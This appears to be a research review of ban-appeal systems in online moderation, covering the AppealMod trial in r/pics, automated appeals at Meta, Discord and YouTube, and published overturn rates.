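Hiding a rule can even make a reviewer less accurate. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) studies users who are unsure which rule applies, and a reviewer who can choose how much to reveal. In one example, users deserve to pass if they score at least 0, but the actual rule requires a score of at least two-thirds, and users think there is an even chance that it requires more than 100. A deserving user who scores a little under two-thirds could raise their score enough to pass, but has less reason to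 try when the effort may well achieve nothing. If the reviewer told users that the requirement was not above 100, more deserving users would pass. Finding the best amount to reveal is another NP-hard problem when users' beliefs can take any form.

The same thing can happen with the five-minute form. A sincere user who values returning at 20 minutes of effort, but thinks only one appeal in five succeeds, expects a benefit worth 4 minutes and gives up. If the moderators explain what they look for and the user now puts the chance at one in two, the expected benefit rises to 10 minutes and the user completes the form. An insincere user who values returning at only 3 minutes, but has a tool that takes 30 seconds, would appeal in either case, because a one-in-five chance is still worth 36 seconds.

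One compromise is to publish the standard but keep some detection methods private. Under Wikipedia's published blocking policy, administrators may unblock a user early if the user "agrees to desist and appears to have learned from the matter". A troublemaker who reads this knows what to claim, but still has to convince an administrator who can look at their past edits. The same standard would be easier to exploit if the reviewer saw only the appeal, because a chatbot can write a convincing account of lessons learned.

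With language models, the standard and the method are harder to separate because the prompt that defines a good appeal is itself a version of the community's rules. Hiding the prompt prevents members from debating the rules that the software really applies, as Neumann and colleagues warned, but publishing it lets users practice their appeals against its exact text.

### Gaming or improvement?

Some of what looks like gaming may be what moderators want. Gaming changes only the sign that a reviewer checks, while improvement also changes the quality that the sign is supposed to indicate. A user who copies a stranger's explanation of a rule is gaming the appeal, but someone who looks up the rule and understands it for the first time has improved, even if they only wanted to pass.

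The model of Hardt and colleagues judges the Jury's decision by the Contestant's original input, so accepting a user who learned the rule because of the appeal would count as an error. That suits a spam filter, but many volunteer moderators hope that an appeal will change the person who makes it. For them, a predictable question with a well-known answer could still be worth asking if people had to learn something to answer it.

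Some evidence suggests that users improve when they know the rules. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites earlier research in which explaining removals made users less likely to break rules later. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024) reports a randomised experiment with 97,616 people in 33 subreddits, which tested a Reddit feature that checked posts against a community's rules as users wrote them. The feature could show users a message or stop them from submitting. With it, more posts stayed up, moderators had fewer reports to review, and posts attracted more engagement. The increase in engagement would be surprising if users had merely learned to get bad posts past the check.

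*Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022), a study of 412 million Facebook comments, found that after Facebook's software deleted a comment, its author broke the rules less often. This result is hard to interpret because the study measured rule-breaking by how many later comments the system hid or deleted. A user who learned to word insults so that the software missed them would also appear to break the rules less often, even if they had not become more civil.

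An automated appeals system would have the same problem. If its measure of success were how many returning users its filters caught, skilled evaders would count as successes. Moderators would need a separate check, such as reports from other members or a manual review of a sample of returning users' later comments.

### Human reviewers follow scripts too

Human moderators can be predictable too. Atreja and colleagues found that moderators handled appeals in much the same way in every community they studied. Every Discord server that Lee and colleagues studied first asked users why the moderators had penalised them, and almost all also asked why the moderators should accept the appeal. One server's form includes the question "Do you realize this is your last chance?" This may impress on a user how serious the situation is, but everyone who wants to return knows to answer yes, and people were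 sending planned answers like this to human moderators long before software could read them.

A moderator, however, can ask unscripted questions. One Discord moderator disliked forms because they leave no way to clarify a doubtful answer. The r/politicalhumor moderator had met users who sounded reasonable until someone engaged with them, and a prepared statement would not have revealed their temper.

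A language model could also vary its questions, for example by asking how a particular reply might have affected the person who received it, so that users would have no single answer to share. But a user can have a chatbot answer that question too, and its answers will stay calm. Varying the questions also makes appeals less consistent, because some users will get harder ones. Follow-up questions are therefore most useful when the reviewer can compare the answers with something outside the conversation, such as the deleted comment or the user's record.

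The larger difference may be scale. If a user's story fools one tired moderator, a colleague may recognise it next time, but a story that works on a model could work in every subreddit that uses the same model with similar instructions. The operator could correct the weakness everywhere at once, but only after somebody noticed it.

Moderators can make a deceptive appeal less valuable by monitoring users after letting them back in. Some Discord moderators watch these users closely for a while, and under Wikipedia's policy, users who offend again after an earlier unblock may have their next request declined. A troll who expects a new ban within the hour has less to gain from returning. That might be enough to discourage trolls from filling out a five-minute form, but if a tool can write the appeal in 30 seconds, returning would have to be worth almost nothing to deter them.

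## How much of an appeal can be automated if a human still decides?

Moderators can let software do most of the work before a decision and still make the decision themselves. AppealMod, which Atreja and colleagues designed around what moderators had told them, seems to be the only such system tested in a controlled trial on real ban appeals. Its bot follows a fixed script and uses no language model. Most of the system's effect comes from friction, meaning effort deliberately added to a process so that fewer people complete it.

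Making messages harder to send is an old way to reduce unwanted ones. Atreja and colleagues cite a 1992 proposal to make an email sender's computer do a fairly demanding calculation before each message went out, which would matter little to someone writing to a friend but a lot to a spammer. MetaFilter, an online community, charged new members five dollars and made them wait before posting. Ban appeals on Reddit, by contrast, took far less effort to send than to judge.

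### From the first message to the decision

An appeal goes through AppealMod in five steps.

1. The user replies to the ban message. The bot answers with a link to a web form and explains that moderators will review the appeal once the user has completed it.
2. The bot archives the conversation, which removes it from the moderators' inbox. If the user writes again, the bot sends a reminder about the form.
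3. The user fills in the form. Each user can submit it only once and cannot change the answers afterwards.
4. The bot returns the conversation to the top of the inbox, tells the user that moderators now have it, and adds a summary of the answers that only moderators can see.
5. A moderator reads the summary, checks the user's history, asks further questions if necessary, and grants or denies the appeal. The bot ignores everything the user writes from this point on.

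After the copied ban reason, the form has three open questions. Users describe what they did and the circumstances, say how they will avoid doing it again, and explain in their own words which rule they broke. The researchers chose open questions because they thought regret would be harder to fake in writing than by ticking a box, though chatbots have since made written regret easier to fake.

Users then had to select which of five comments r/pics should allow. All five contained offensive language. Three insulted or threatened the person addressed, while the other two swore about somebody outside the conversation. The moderators considered only those two acceptable. A user who just looked for rude words would have rejected all five. Someone who ticked boxes at random would have found the right combination about once in 32 attempts, but everybody saw the same set, so users could have shared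 the answer.

### What happened in r/pics

The trial ran from April to August 2022. The software randomly split 880 users who appealed bans between AppealMod and Reddit's ordinary process. Users did not know about the experiment. The moderators consented on the community's behalf, and the university's ethics board approved the arrangement.

| | Ordinary process | AppealMod |
|---|---|---|
| Users who appealed | 438 | 442 |
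| Appeals that moderators could see | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic first messages | 58 | 57 |
| Toxic first messages that moderators could see | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals that moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals that moderators granted | 48 | 42 |

Moderators had 70% fewer appeals to review and answered 60% fewer. The work saved came from having fewer conversations, not shorter ones. In both groups, the median conversation had five messages, and moderators wrote about 210 characters in it. In a debriefing, a moderator speaking for the team said the form had spared them several rounds of questions, but the medians do not show this. Users who completed the form may have had more to discuss.

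In the AppealMod group, 52 of the 57 toxic first messages never reached a moderator. Changing the toxicity threshold made little difference, as moderators saw 8 of 81 toxic messages at the lower setting and 2 of 29 at the higher one. Users who got through rarely took out their frustration on moderators. Three of the 131 completed forms contained new abuse, and in later exchanges 10 of 207 messages were toxic, compared with 12 of 326 in the ordinary process.

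Atreja and colleagues also report that moderators answered 80% of the appeals they could see under AppealMod, compared with 60% under the ordinary process. This comparison leaves out users who abandoned the form. Of all users who appealed, 24% heard from a moderator under AppealMod and 60% under the ordinary process. Another 26 users completed the form, which took a median of 4 minutes and 50 seconds, but got no answer from a person.

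The moderators could also tell which users had gone through AppealMod, because those appeals came with a summary. They had helped design the tool and knew how much effort those users had made. Both facts could have made them more willing to reply, whatever those users wrote.

### Did fewer people get back in?

Atreja and colleagues predicted that AppealMod would not reduce the number of successful appeals, and they treat the trial as support for this. Moderators granted 42 appeals in one group and 48 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. But 880 appeals are too few to show that the two processes have the same success rate.

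The rates were 42/442, or 9.5%, with AppealMod and 48/438, or 11.0%, without it. The difference is −1.5 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary between trials of this size, is

√(0.095 × 0.905 / 442 + 0.110 × 0.890 / 438) ≈ 0.020, or 2.0 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed difference:

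−1.5 ± (1.96 × 2.04) ≈ −5.5 to +2.5 percentage points

At the lower end, AppealMod would have halved the success rate, from 11.0% to about 5.5%, which means 24 fewer successful appeals among 442 users. At the upper end, there would be 11 more. An interval for the ratio of the two rates, which also allows for uncertainty in the ordinary rate, runs from 0.59 to 1.28, so the largest plausible loss is about 41%. By either method, the trial's results are consistent with either no harm or a serious loss.

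A larger trial could settle this. To make the interval half as wide, the researchers would have needed four times as many appeals, or about 3,500. At the rate r/pics received them, that would have taken 16 months.

Moderators granted 32% of the appeals they saw under AppealMod, compared with 11% under the ordinary process. Even if the same number of people got back in under each, they could have been different kinds of people. The form may have helped some users whose one-line appeals moderators would otherwise have ignored and discouraged others who would have succeeded.

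### The 311 appeals that nobody read

AppealMod leaves every decision to a moderator, but 70% of the users in its group never got a decision. A critic can reasonably say that friction ended most of the cases and moderators decided only the rest.

Atreja and colleagues reply that the people who gave up were mostly the right ones. Their discussion describes them as either insincere or toxic. However, only 52 of the 311 had sent a toxic first message, so 259 of them, or 83%, had not. The claim that these users were insincere depends on the r/pics classifier, because users whose first messages it rated more likely to succeed were also more likely to complete the form. If p is the predicted probability of success, the researchers' fitted model gives

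probability of completing the form = 1 / (1 + e^(1.051 − 3.408p))

The form selected for promising appeals. A user with no predicted chance of success had a 26% probability of completing it, compared with 66% for a user with a predicted chance of 50% and 84% for a user with a predicted chance of 80%. But according to the same model, about a third of users with an even chance of success gave up.

Other points also support the researchers. Moderators would have asked for much of the information on the form anyway, so a user with a good case does not waste effort by filling it in. The form also tells users what to write, which many do not know. The ordinary process loses users too. The moderator at the debriefing said that users sometimes missed a message during the long exchanges and dropped out, and that the team did not pursue them.

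The form's treatment of people who did nothing wrong is harder to defend. The form suits people who want a second chance much better than people who want a moderator's mistake corrected, because its questions are about which rule the user broke and how they will avoid doing it again. A user whose joke a moderator misunderstood can't answer either question honestly, even though they may have the best case of all.

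Language may have been another obstacle. r/pics accepts only English, and explaining your motives in a second language is harder than writing a caption in it. Atreja and colleagues acknowledge that non-native speakers may have given up more often. The form was also on an outside survey site, and a cautious user might not follow a link from an automated account. The researchers did not collect demographic information or ask users about the experience, so nobody knows how much the language or the link mattered. Earlier research they cite suggests that additional barriers can make a process seem less fair, and that many customers find chatbots frustrating.

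The ordinary process also left many appeals unanswered, but a moderator could notice a good one. AppealMod puts abandoned appeals in an archive that moderators have no particular reason to open.

If moderators had read a random 50 of the 311 abandoned appeals and found none they would have granted, they could have been fairly confident that fewer than 6% of the 311 deserved to succeed. That could still have been up to 18 people, but the team would have had direct evidence about the users who gave up. Moderators could also let users tick a box to say that the ban was a mistake, and read those appeals without requiring the rest of the form. Some insincere users would tick it too, so the team would lose part of the time it had saved.

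Without such checks, a filtered queue is a poor guide to the quality of the bans. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper about measuring moderation on large platforms, argues that appeals are too selective to estimate how many errors a system makes but can still establish a minimum. Each ban reversed because it was a mistake is a known error, and mistaken bans that nobody appealed can only add to the total. Friction makes this minimum less informative because fewer mistakes come to light. The 42 successful appeals in r/pics do not establish even a minimum, because moderators may have granted many of them out of forgiveness. Moderators would have to record the reason for each reversal to know how many of the bans were mistakes.

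### Other ways to divide the work

Software can also help after a moderator has opened the appeal, or it can decide only the appeals that deserve to succeed. These options address different moderator concerns.

| Arrangement | Less work for moderators | Protection from abuse | Protection for sincere appeals | Resistance to planned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form before human review | Large saving | Strong | Users may give up | Weak if a chatbot fills in the form |
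| Software gathers the user's history | Saves searching | None | Moderator still reads the appeal | Good, because a record is hard to fake |
| Model summarises the appeal and cites a rule | Saves reading | Good, if moderators read only the summary | Depends on whether moderators check it | Little, unless it uses the user's record |
| Several moderators vote on selected cases | Adds work | None | Corrects some individual mistakes | Some, because a story must fool more people |
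| Software grants, people deny | Small saving | Little | Only a person can refuse | Weak |

Only automatic granting takes any decisions away from moderators.

### Gathering the user's history

Software can already do much of the searching that moderators described. A Reddit app called *modmail userinfo* responds to a user's message with a note that only moderators can see. The note lists the account's age, the user's recent activity in other subreddits, any comments moderators recently removed, and the team's own notes on the user. The information stays in the conversation even if the user later deletes the account.

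This arrangement closely matches what the moderators want, because the app presents facts without making recommendations. It also makes planned answers less useful. But moderators still have to read the abuse and open the comments to learn what the user was doing in a particular subreddit.

### Summaries and suggested rules

A language model can go further and summarise what an appeal contains. In large moderation systems, models help human reviewers by summarising long threads and drafting explanations based on the written policy, according to *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026). For a ban appeal, a model could place the deleted comment next to the rule it allegedly broke and flag that the user answered only one of the moderators' two questions.

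Such a summary could protect moderators from abuse without making the user fill in a form. However, the model may leave out the words that matter. Kath and colleagues describe an experiment in which models often censored toxic expressions when explaining a piece of content, which removed the cues the researchers needed. A summary that reported only "the user repeats offensive language" would make the r/pics user's question about a slur look like another offence. To prevent this, the tool could hide the original words behind a button that moderators could open before every denial. They would then read more abuse than they do under AppealMod, but would not have to rely on the model's interpretation.

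Moderators may also accept a suggested rule without checking it enough. This tendency, called automation bias, can turn a recommendation into the actual decision. Quoting the rule's exact wording alongside the comment at least makes a wrong suggestion easier to spot.

### Sending cases to several moderators

*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to decide how many people should look at a case. The tool adds voting to Reddit's moderation queue. When a moderator sends a case to a panel, it stays in the queue until a set number of moderators have voted, and the majority decides. Moderators can't see each other's votes until they have cast their own.

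Venire learns from past decisions to predict how each member of the team would vote. If m is the share of moderators it expects to vote for removal, the probability that two predicted votes chosen at random will differ is

2m(1 − m)

A nine-to-one split gives a score of 0.18, and an even split gives 0.50. Sending the cases with the highest scores to a panel did little to improve consistency in a simulation by Koshy and colleagues. The simulation used comments that five people had each rated for toxicity. One person's rating served as the first decision, a panel added a second rating, and a third broke any tie. When opinion is almost evenly split, another vote is close to random and brings the result little closer to the view of all five raters.

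The best method was to send a comment to a panel when the first decision contradicted the predicted majority. This sent just over 30% of the comments to panels and produced nearly the same consistency as sending all of them. An appeals system could similarly ask for a second opinion when a moderator denies an appeal that most of the team would probably grant.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task, in which 34 paid participants applied r/ChangeMyView's rule against rudeness to comments from that subreddit. About 60% of cases needed a panel. When Venire predicted whether people would largely agree on a comment, it was right 62% of the time, no better than the participants' own predictions.

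Panels would add work for teams that already want less of it. Suppose moderators receive 100 appeals, send 30 to two-person panels, and need a third vote in a third of those. They would cast 140 votes instead of 100. With 60 panels, they would cast 180. But if AppealMod's form had first reduced the 100 appeals to 30, they could send 60% of those to panels and cast only 54 votes. A team could therefore spend some of the time the form saves on deciding the remaining cases more carefully.

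Panels may be better suited to appeals than to new posts. One of the eight moderators whom Koshy and colleagues interviewed beforehand said that after three days the post is gone and the answer no longer matters. A ban still matters after three days, and another moderator suggested using the tool for appeals, so that it could reverse a decision without delaying it. Other moderators were doubtful, and one said that building consensus was not always worth the effort for volunteers with jobs and children.

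Six moderators tried Venire for about 20 minutes each while pretending to be new to r/ChangeMyView, but there are no results from a live community. They mostly used the predictions to decide whether to start a panel, and said the predictions did not change their own view of a comment. One would use a panel when they disagreed with the commenter's politics, to keep that disagreement from affecting the result. These are self-reports, and the predictions may have influenced the moderators without their noticing.

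Giving the appeal to a colleague who had no part in the ban needs no prediction, and Mastodon's *Moderation Decisions and Appeals* already requires it. A subreddit with one active moderator could not follow this rule. Reddit has tried to make moderators more consistent through training. PiunikaWeb reported that the tools Reddit announced in March 2026 included a queue where new moderators practise on real examples from their subreddit and experienced colleagues explain the difficult ones.

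### Granting automatically and denying by hand

If moderators mainly fear that software will reject sincere appeals, they could let it grant appeals but never deny them. The software would lift a ban when it predicted with high confidence that the team would do so, and pass every other appeal to a person. A mistaken grant is easier to correct than a mistaken denial, because moderators can ban the user again. No volunteer community seems to have published a test of this arrangement.

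If software could grant appeals but only moderators could reject them, even perfect software would leave r/pics moderators most of the queue to read, including nearly all the abuse, because they grant only about one appeal in eight. The software would be more useful if users first had to complete a form like AppealMod's. Moderators granted 42 of the 131 appeals that came through that form, so perfect software could have handled about a third of them.

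Real software would make mistakes. By the rough estimate given earlier, moderators had not granted about 30% of the appeals that the r/pics classifier predicted would succeed. Moderators could automatically grant only the appeals with the most confident predictions, but that would save them even less work.

Rehearsed answers are the bigger problem, because a user who found the right wording would get back in at once, without anybody checking the claims. Moderators would also lose the conversation in which they judge whether someone is ready to return. Granting appeals automatically therefore makes most sense for bans where remorse is irrelevant. For example, if a keyword filter banned someone because an innocent word contained a prohibited string, a language model could recognise the error from the deleted comment, without relying on what the user wrote in the appeal.

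### Tools since the trial

No one seems to have published another controlled trial of a ban-appeals tool in a volunteer community since AppealMod's, but independent developers have continued to build such tools. One on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, is an "AI-shielded ban appeal processor" for Reddit, described as a way to protect moderators from toxic content and help them decide faster and more fairly. Another recent tool gives moderators a summary of each appeal, warnings about threats or admitted ban evasion, the rules that probably apply and a draft reply, and takes no action itself. These descriptions show that developers share the moderators' preference for a human decision, but they provide no evidence of how well the tools work.

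Reddit's language-model tools still deal with posts and comments. Releasebot's *Reddit Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, records that in September Reddit opened Rules Hub to communities that had not configured AutoModerator and improved the model so it could enforce more kinds of rules. As a result, some rules that had been off could turn on, and Reddit said it would contact the affected communities first. If an appeals tool worked this way, an update could change which cases reached a moderator without the team changing anything.

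The r/pics moderators liked AppealMod enough to ask for it on every appeal after the trial. Atreja and colleagues had not agreed to this when they published their results, because they had no plan for maintaining it. Twice during the trial, a fault in the survey service prevented the bot from collecting completed forms for several hours, and the bot did not notify users of the delay. AppealMod also depended on Reddit's public interface for outside software. According to Releasebot, Reddit stopped accepting new requests for access to it on 31 October 2026 and will end the remaining access in March 2027, so a team that wanted AppealMod would have to rebuild it on Reddit's own developer platform.

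## What happens when platforms automate appeals, and what does the law require?

The r/pics moderators could insist on reading every appeal because only about 24 arrived each day. Platform reviewers face far larger numbers. In 2025 YouTube closed 12 million channels, or about 33,000 a day, according to Creator Handbook. Meta disables billions of accounts a year, according to *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* by Michael McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions. Facebook and Instagram had hundreds of billions of pieces of content in three months, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*. Meta removed less than 1% of it, which could still mean hundreds of millions of removals.

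### Why platforms automate

Software can answer everyone quickly. In March, Meta released an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram that it says typically responds in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). Its newer enforcement systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, while it previously covered about 80 languages. This could greatly help people who appeal in a language that few reviewers read.

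The work is also bad for the people who do it. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman, in Verfassungsblog's *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (2024), describe platform reviewers as poorly paid, closely watched and held to quotas that leave no time for nuance. Large platforms outsource most of the work to countries with lower wages and weaker protections. Griffin and Stallman doubt that having such a worker glance at a post serves the user's dignity. Volunteer moderators put up with abuse in appeals because they value the conversation, but a contractor with a quota may have to read the abuse without ever getting to talk with the user.

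Meta also says its newer systems are more accurate. In early tests, they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. These are Meta's own results for one kind of violation, and they cover first decisions, not appeals.

### A test of full automation on one day of tweets

The best independent evidence comes from *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). Native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets in eight languages, drawn from all 375 million public tweets posted on one day in September 2022. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had removed them only slightly more often than harmless ones.

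Tonneau and colleagues then asked what would happen if software removed every tweet it classified as hateful. They tested the best public classifier for each language, and also GPT-5.1 without giving it any examples. No setting caught most of the hate without also removing a great deal of harmless speech. Many of the false positives were merely rude. Others quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it, the mistake the r/pics moderator expected.

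Part of the difficulty is that only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or 2,900 in a million. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the classifiers scored highest. In a million tweets, that top 3.2% would be 32,000 tweets, roughly 1,450 of them hateful. Software that deleted them all would remove about 21 harmless tweets for each hateful one and still miss about half of the hateful tweets.

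The same scores are useful for deciding what people should read first. Tonneau and colleagues simulated moderators working down a list of tweets ranked by predicted hatefulness and early popularity. With the number of moderators the company had reported, the simulated moderators prevented an average of 24.5% of users' exposure to hate, estimated from engagement with the tweets, in the six languages with staffing figures. Moderation worked fairly well in English, French and German, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained almost unmoderated.

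The platform could have afforded to hire more reviewers. At $20 an hour, adjusted for local prices, preventing 80% of exposure to hate would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the hate stayed online because of how the platform spent its money, and that software should sort cases for human reviewers, not replace the reviewers.

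These results do not carry over directly to appeals. Successful appeals are much more common than hateful tweets. r/pics granted 12.9% of its appeals, about 45 times the share of tweets that were hateful. An error rate that would be disastrous across a whole platform could therefore be tolerable in an appeals queue. GPT-5.1 is also no longer a leading model. The study is weak evidence that software would decide appeals badly, but it is a good reason to check the claim that platforms cannot afford human reviewers.

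If Meta disables two billion accounts a year, 1% of the owners appeal, and each appeal takes ten minutes to review, Meta would need about 1,700 full-time reviewers. At $20 an hour, their wages would total about $67 million a year. If 10% appealed, Meta would need about 17,000 reviewers, more than the 15,000 moderators whom Griffin and Stallman counted at Facebook in 2024. All of these inputs are guesses, and the share who appeal is the least certain, because spammers who run thousands of accounts could also send thousands of appeals. Meta would probably need software to filter those out, but people could still read the rest.

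### Wrongful bans at Meta

In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside firms. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) identifies these firms as companies like Accenture. Meta promised that people would keep "a key role" in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts.

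Press coverage gave a different impression. Citing the New York Times, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that Meta had said AI would get more power both to judge accounts and to handle appeals. Months later, Meta laid off thousands of employees, including some who did that work. Both descriptions can be true, because people could play a key role in difficult appeals while software decided the ordinary ones.

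Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March, Meta told her she had broken its rules on fraud and deception and that it would delete the accounts. She appealed, but a week later Meta refused and told her she could not ask for another review. Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took them over. She sent identity documents, complained to a federal agency and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but got the accounts back only after the New York Times intervened. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

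Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that its older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about. It isn't clear that the appeals were automated too. Constantin describes Hanson's appeal as automated, but a refusal after a week, with no further review, could equally have come from a hurried employee.

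The 13% figure is limited evidence too. If Meta's staff would wrongly ban 100 accounts, the new tools would wrongly ban 87, but nobody outside the company can tell whether that is 87 out of a thousand or out of a million. The figure also covers moderation in general, not how well anyone corrects mistakes on appeal.

AI-run support is different from AI-run appeals. Meta's assistant can explain why a post was removed, list the options for appealing and track the result, which confused users would welcome. But it can also reset passwords, and that power to change accounts makes it worth attacking. In May 2026, according to Constantin, hackers used Meta's customer-service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

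### The Oversight Board on account bans

The Oversight Board normally rules on individual posts. On 4 June 2026, in *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, it ruled for the first time on whether Meta had been right to disable a whole account. The Board upheld the ban on the Instagram account, which had more than 70,000 followers and had twice posted a picture of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

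Meta's internal experts disabled the account because of the threats. Under Meta's rules, an account loses access automatically once it collects a certain number of strikes, but this one was close to but below the limit. The experts acted after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and nobody at Meta had reviewed the two threats before then. The case therefore provides no direct evidence about automated bans, but it shows that human review can fail by never taking place.

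The evidence about automation comes from public comments to the Oversight Board. More than 750 people sent comments that met the Board's terms, and most described losing accounts for reasons they did not understand or thought were wrong. Many had lost accounts over alleged child exploitation content and said they had never posted anything of the kind. Many also believed that software had decided their appeals, which in some cases Meta had "denied within moments". The Board calls these reports anecdotal. People with a grievance are the most likely to write in, and users can see how fast an answer came but not whether a person or software gave it.

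The Board wrote that an appeal is not effective if a company puts the same decision through the same automated process and expects a different result. A model given the same post and rule will usually produce the same result, so the Board wants users to be able to explain themselves in writing, which gives any reviewer something new to consider. It accepts that AI can make reviews more accurate, and asks companies to prioritize human review in edge cases, especially where a single violation is enough for a permanent ban. It also wants companies to tell users what part automation played.

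The Board found that Meta's published rules contradict each other on whether a user may lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes or after ten. Instagram has no temporary suspensions. Its only penalty short of a permanent ban is a block on live broadcasting, a feature open only to users with more than 1,000 followers, many of whom never use it. Someone reviewing an Instagram appeal therefore can't offer a compromise such as a month's suspension, although volunteer moderators routinely do.

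Meta welcomed the decision and said it would respond after a review, according to AndroGuider's *Meta's Oversight Board Calls for Transparency and Due Process in Account Bans* (2026). Meta has no formal recommendations to answer because the case was a pilot and the Board issued only general principles. Banned users cannot yet take their own cases to the Board.

### Discord's mistaken bans

In July 2026, Discord admitted that it had banned thousands of people over harmless pictures such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. In a statement included in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, the company said it had banned around 8,200 people since May, plus another 200 over one weekend. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* reported slightly lower figures from Discord's technology chief. The bans applied to all of Discord,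 and the volunteer moderators of individual servers had no part in them.

Discord compares uploaded images with known harmful material, and an innocent grid can look similar enough to match. The system is supposed to block the user's uploads while an employee reviews the image, but a bug made it ban the user instead. The same bug stopped accounts from being restored automatically after Discord had cleared them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026).

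Discord's process required an employee to judge every flagged image, but the software banned users before that review and left the bans in place afterward, so the employee did not have the final say. A more accurate image classifier would have made this failure rarer without fixing it, because the fault was in the software that carries out decisions. A writer at Windows Central doubted that anyone had looked at the images at all, and a note that other users attached to Discord's post disputed its claim that everyone affected had regained access.

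A fault that wrongly banned thousands of people over two months should have been obvious from their complaints, and Discord conceded that it should have noticed sooner. However, the incident is not evidence that software decided appeals.

### YouTube's disputed channel terminations

In early November 2025, YouTube creators reported that the company had closed their channels and then rejected their appeals within minutes. They asked how anyone could have watched a channel's videos in that time. YouTube maintained that people reviewed appeals. In a longer reply on 13 November, summarised by PPC Land, it said staff had looked again at hundreds of cases from social media and found no bugs. They had upheld the "vast majority" and reversed a handful.

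According to the same statement, YouTube considers only one appeal for each closed channel and answers further attempts with an automatic email, which may explain some of the instant refusals. A creator who appealed twice would get an immediate rejection the second time, even if a person had read the first appeal carefully. This does not explain quick answers to first appeals. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that YouTube had also admitted to using AI to help process appeals, which could mean anything from sorting the queue to drafting the decision.

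More is known about how the bans happened. YouTube says that it uses both automation and people to find and close channels related to one it has already closed. The owner of Enderman, a technology channel with 350,000 subscribers, said that software had wrongly linked it to a banned account. YouTube later restored the channel. In Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored*, the creator of Chase Car, a channel about electric vehicles, said that an automated system took away the channel's advertising income, a human reviewer cleared the channel, and YouTube closed it for spam months later. The creator also said that a European dispute body had found the closure wrong, but that YouTube had not acted on the ruling.

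Several channels returned only after their owners' posts on X attracted attention. Similarly, at Meta, Rodney needed a newspaper's help and the threatened journalist needed friends inside the company. When the ordinary appeal fails, people who reach a human tend to have an audience or connections, which most banned users lack.

YouTube's check of hundreds of cases is only partly reassuring, because the company was reviewing its own decisions and its sample consisted of people who had complained in public. It did not publish how many of the year's 12 million terminations it had overturned.

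### What overturn rates measure

Some platforms publish overturn rates, though mostly for posts alone or for posts and accounts combined. YouTube released its first in early 2020, as Tubefilter (2020) reported. Automattic, which runs the blogging site Tumblr, publishes its rate to comply with EU law. The EU certifies independent bodies that hear disputes between users and platforms. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* compares the results of two of them, Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights.

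| Who reviewed the decision | What users challenged | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 12,970 site-wide penalties for hateful content, late 2023 | 16% |
| YouTube | 108,779 video removals, late 2019 | 22% |
| Tumblr | 7,423 decisions on posts and accounts, late 2025 | 47% |
| Appeals Centre Europe | About 3,000 decisions where it saw the content | 59% |
| User Rights | Decisions in its concluded cases | 84% |

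(The Tumblr figure leaves out duplicate appeals.)

YouTube's 22% overturn rate on appeal does not by itself show what share of all its removals were wrong. *Video Crackdown?*, an article on the partisan site NewsBusters, quotes the company's report that it removed more than 5.3 million videos by automated means alone in the same three months. At most 2% of removals led to an appeal, and YouTube reinstated 23,471 videos. If every other removal was correct, the error rate was less than half a percent. If the removals that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, YouTube removed over a million videos by mistake.

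People who appeal are not typical of all users who face removals. Spammers may not bother, which would make appeals look more deserving of reversal than removals in general. But people who never saw the notice, or who assumed nobody would read an appeal, don't appeal either.

The overturn rate also depends on who reviews the appeal. Suppose a platform bans 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 200 people appeal, including all 100 who were wrongly banned. A careful reviewer would overturn half of the appealed bans. If the platform ran the same model again on the same posts, it might overturn none, and its published rate of 0% would make its bans look almost perfect.

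Figures from the dispute bodies need even more care. If a platform does not hand over the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe finds for the user by default. RTÉ reported that the centre overturned the platform in more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions, but about two-thirds of those reversals were defaults. When the centre had seen the content, it overturned the platform only about half the time. It also hears complaints about posts that platforms have left up. In the year to March 2026, it ruled against the platform in 70% of 1,400 such cases about hate speech, according to Euronews (2026).

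Account bans are almost absent from these results. The Register's *EU moderation watchdog says social media giants hate taking down hate speech* reported that Appeals Centre Europe received more than 14,000 disputes about suspensions but got enough material to review fewer than 150 of them fully. In its *Transparency Report* (2026), the centre complains that platforms are "unable or unwilling" to provide the content in the vast majority of these cases. According to Dawn, YouTube supplied none during the period covered by the first report, and the centre could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. The independent bodies that could best check whether platforms ban the right people have therefore rarely been able to do so.

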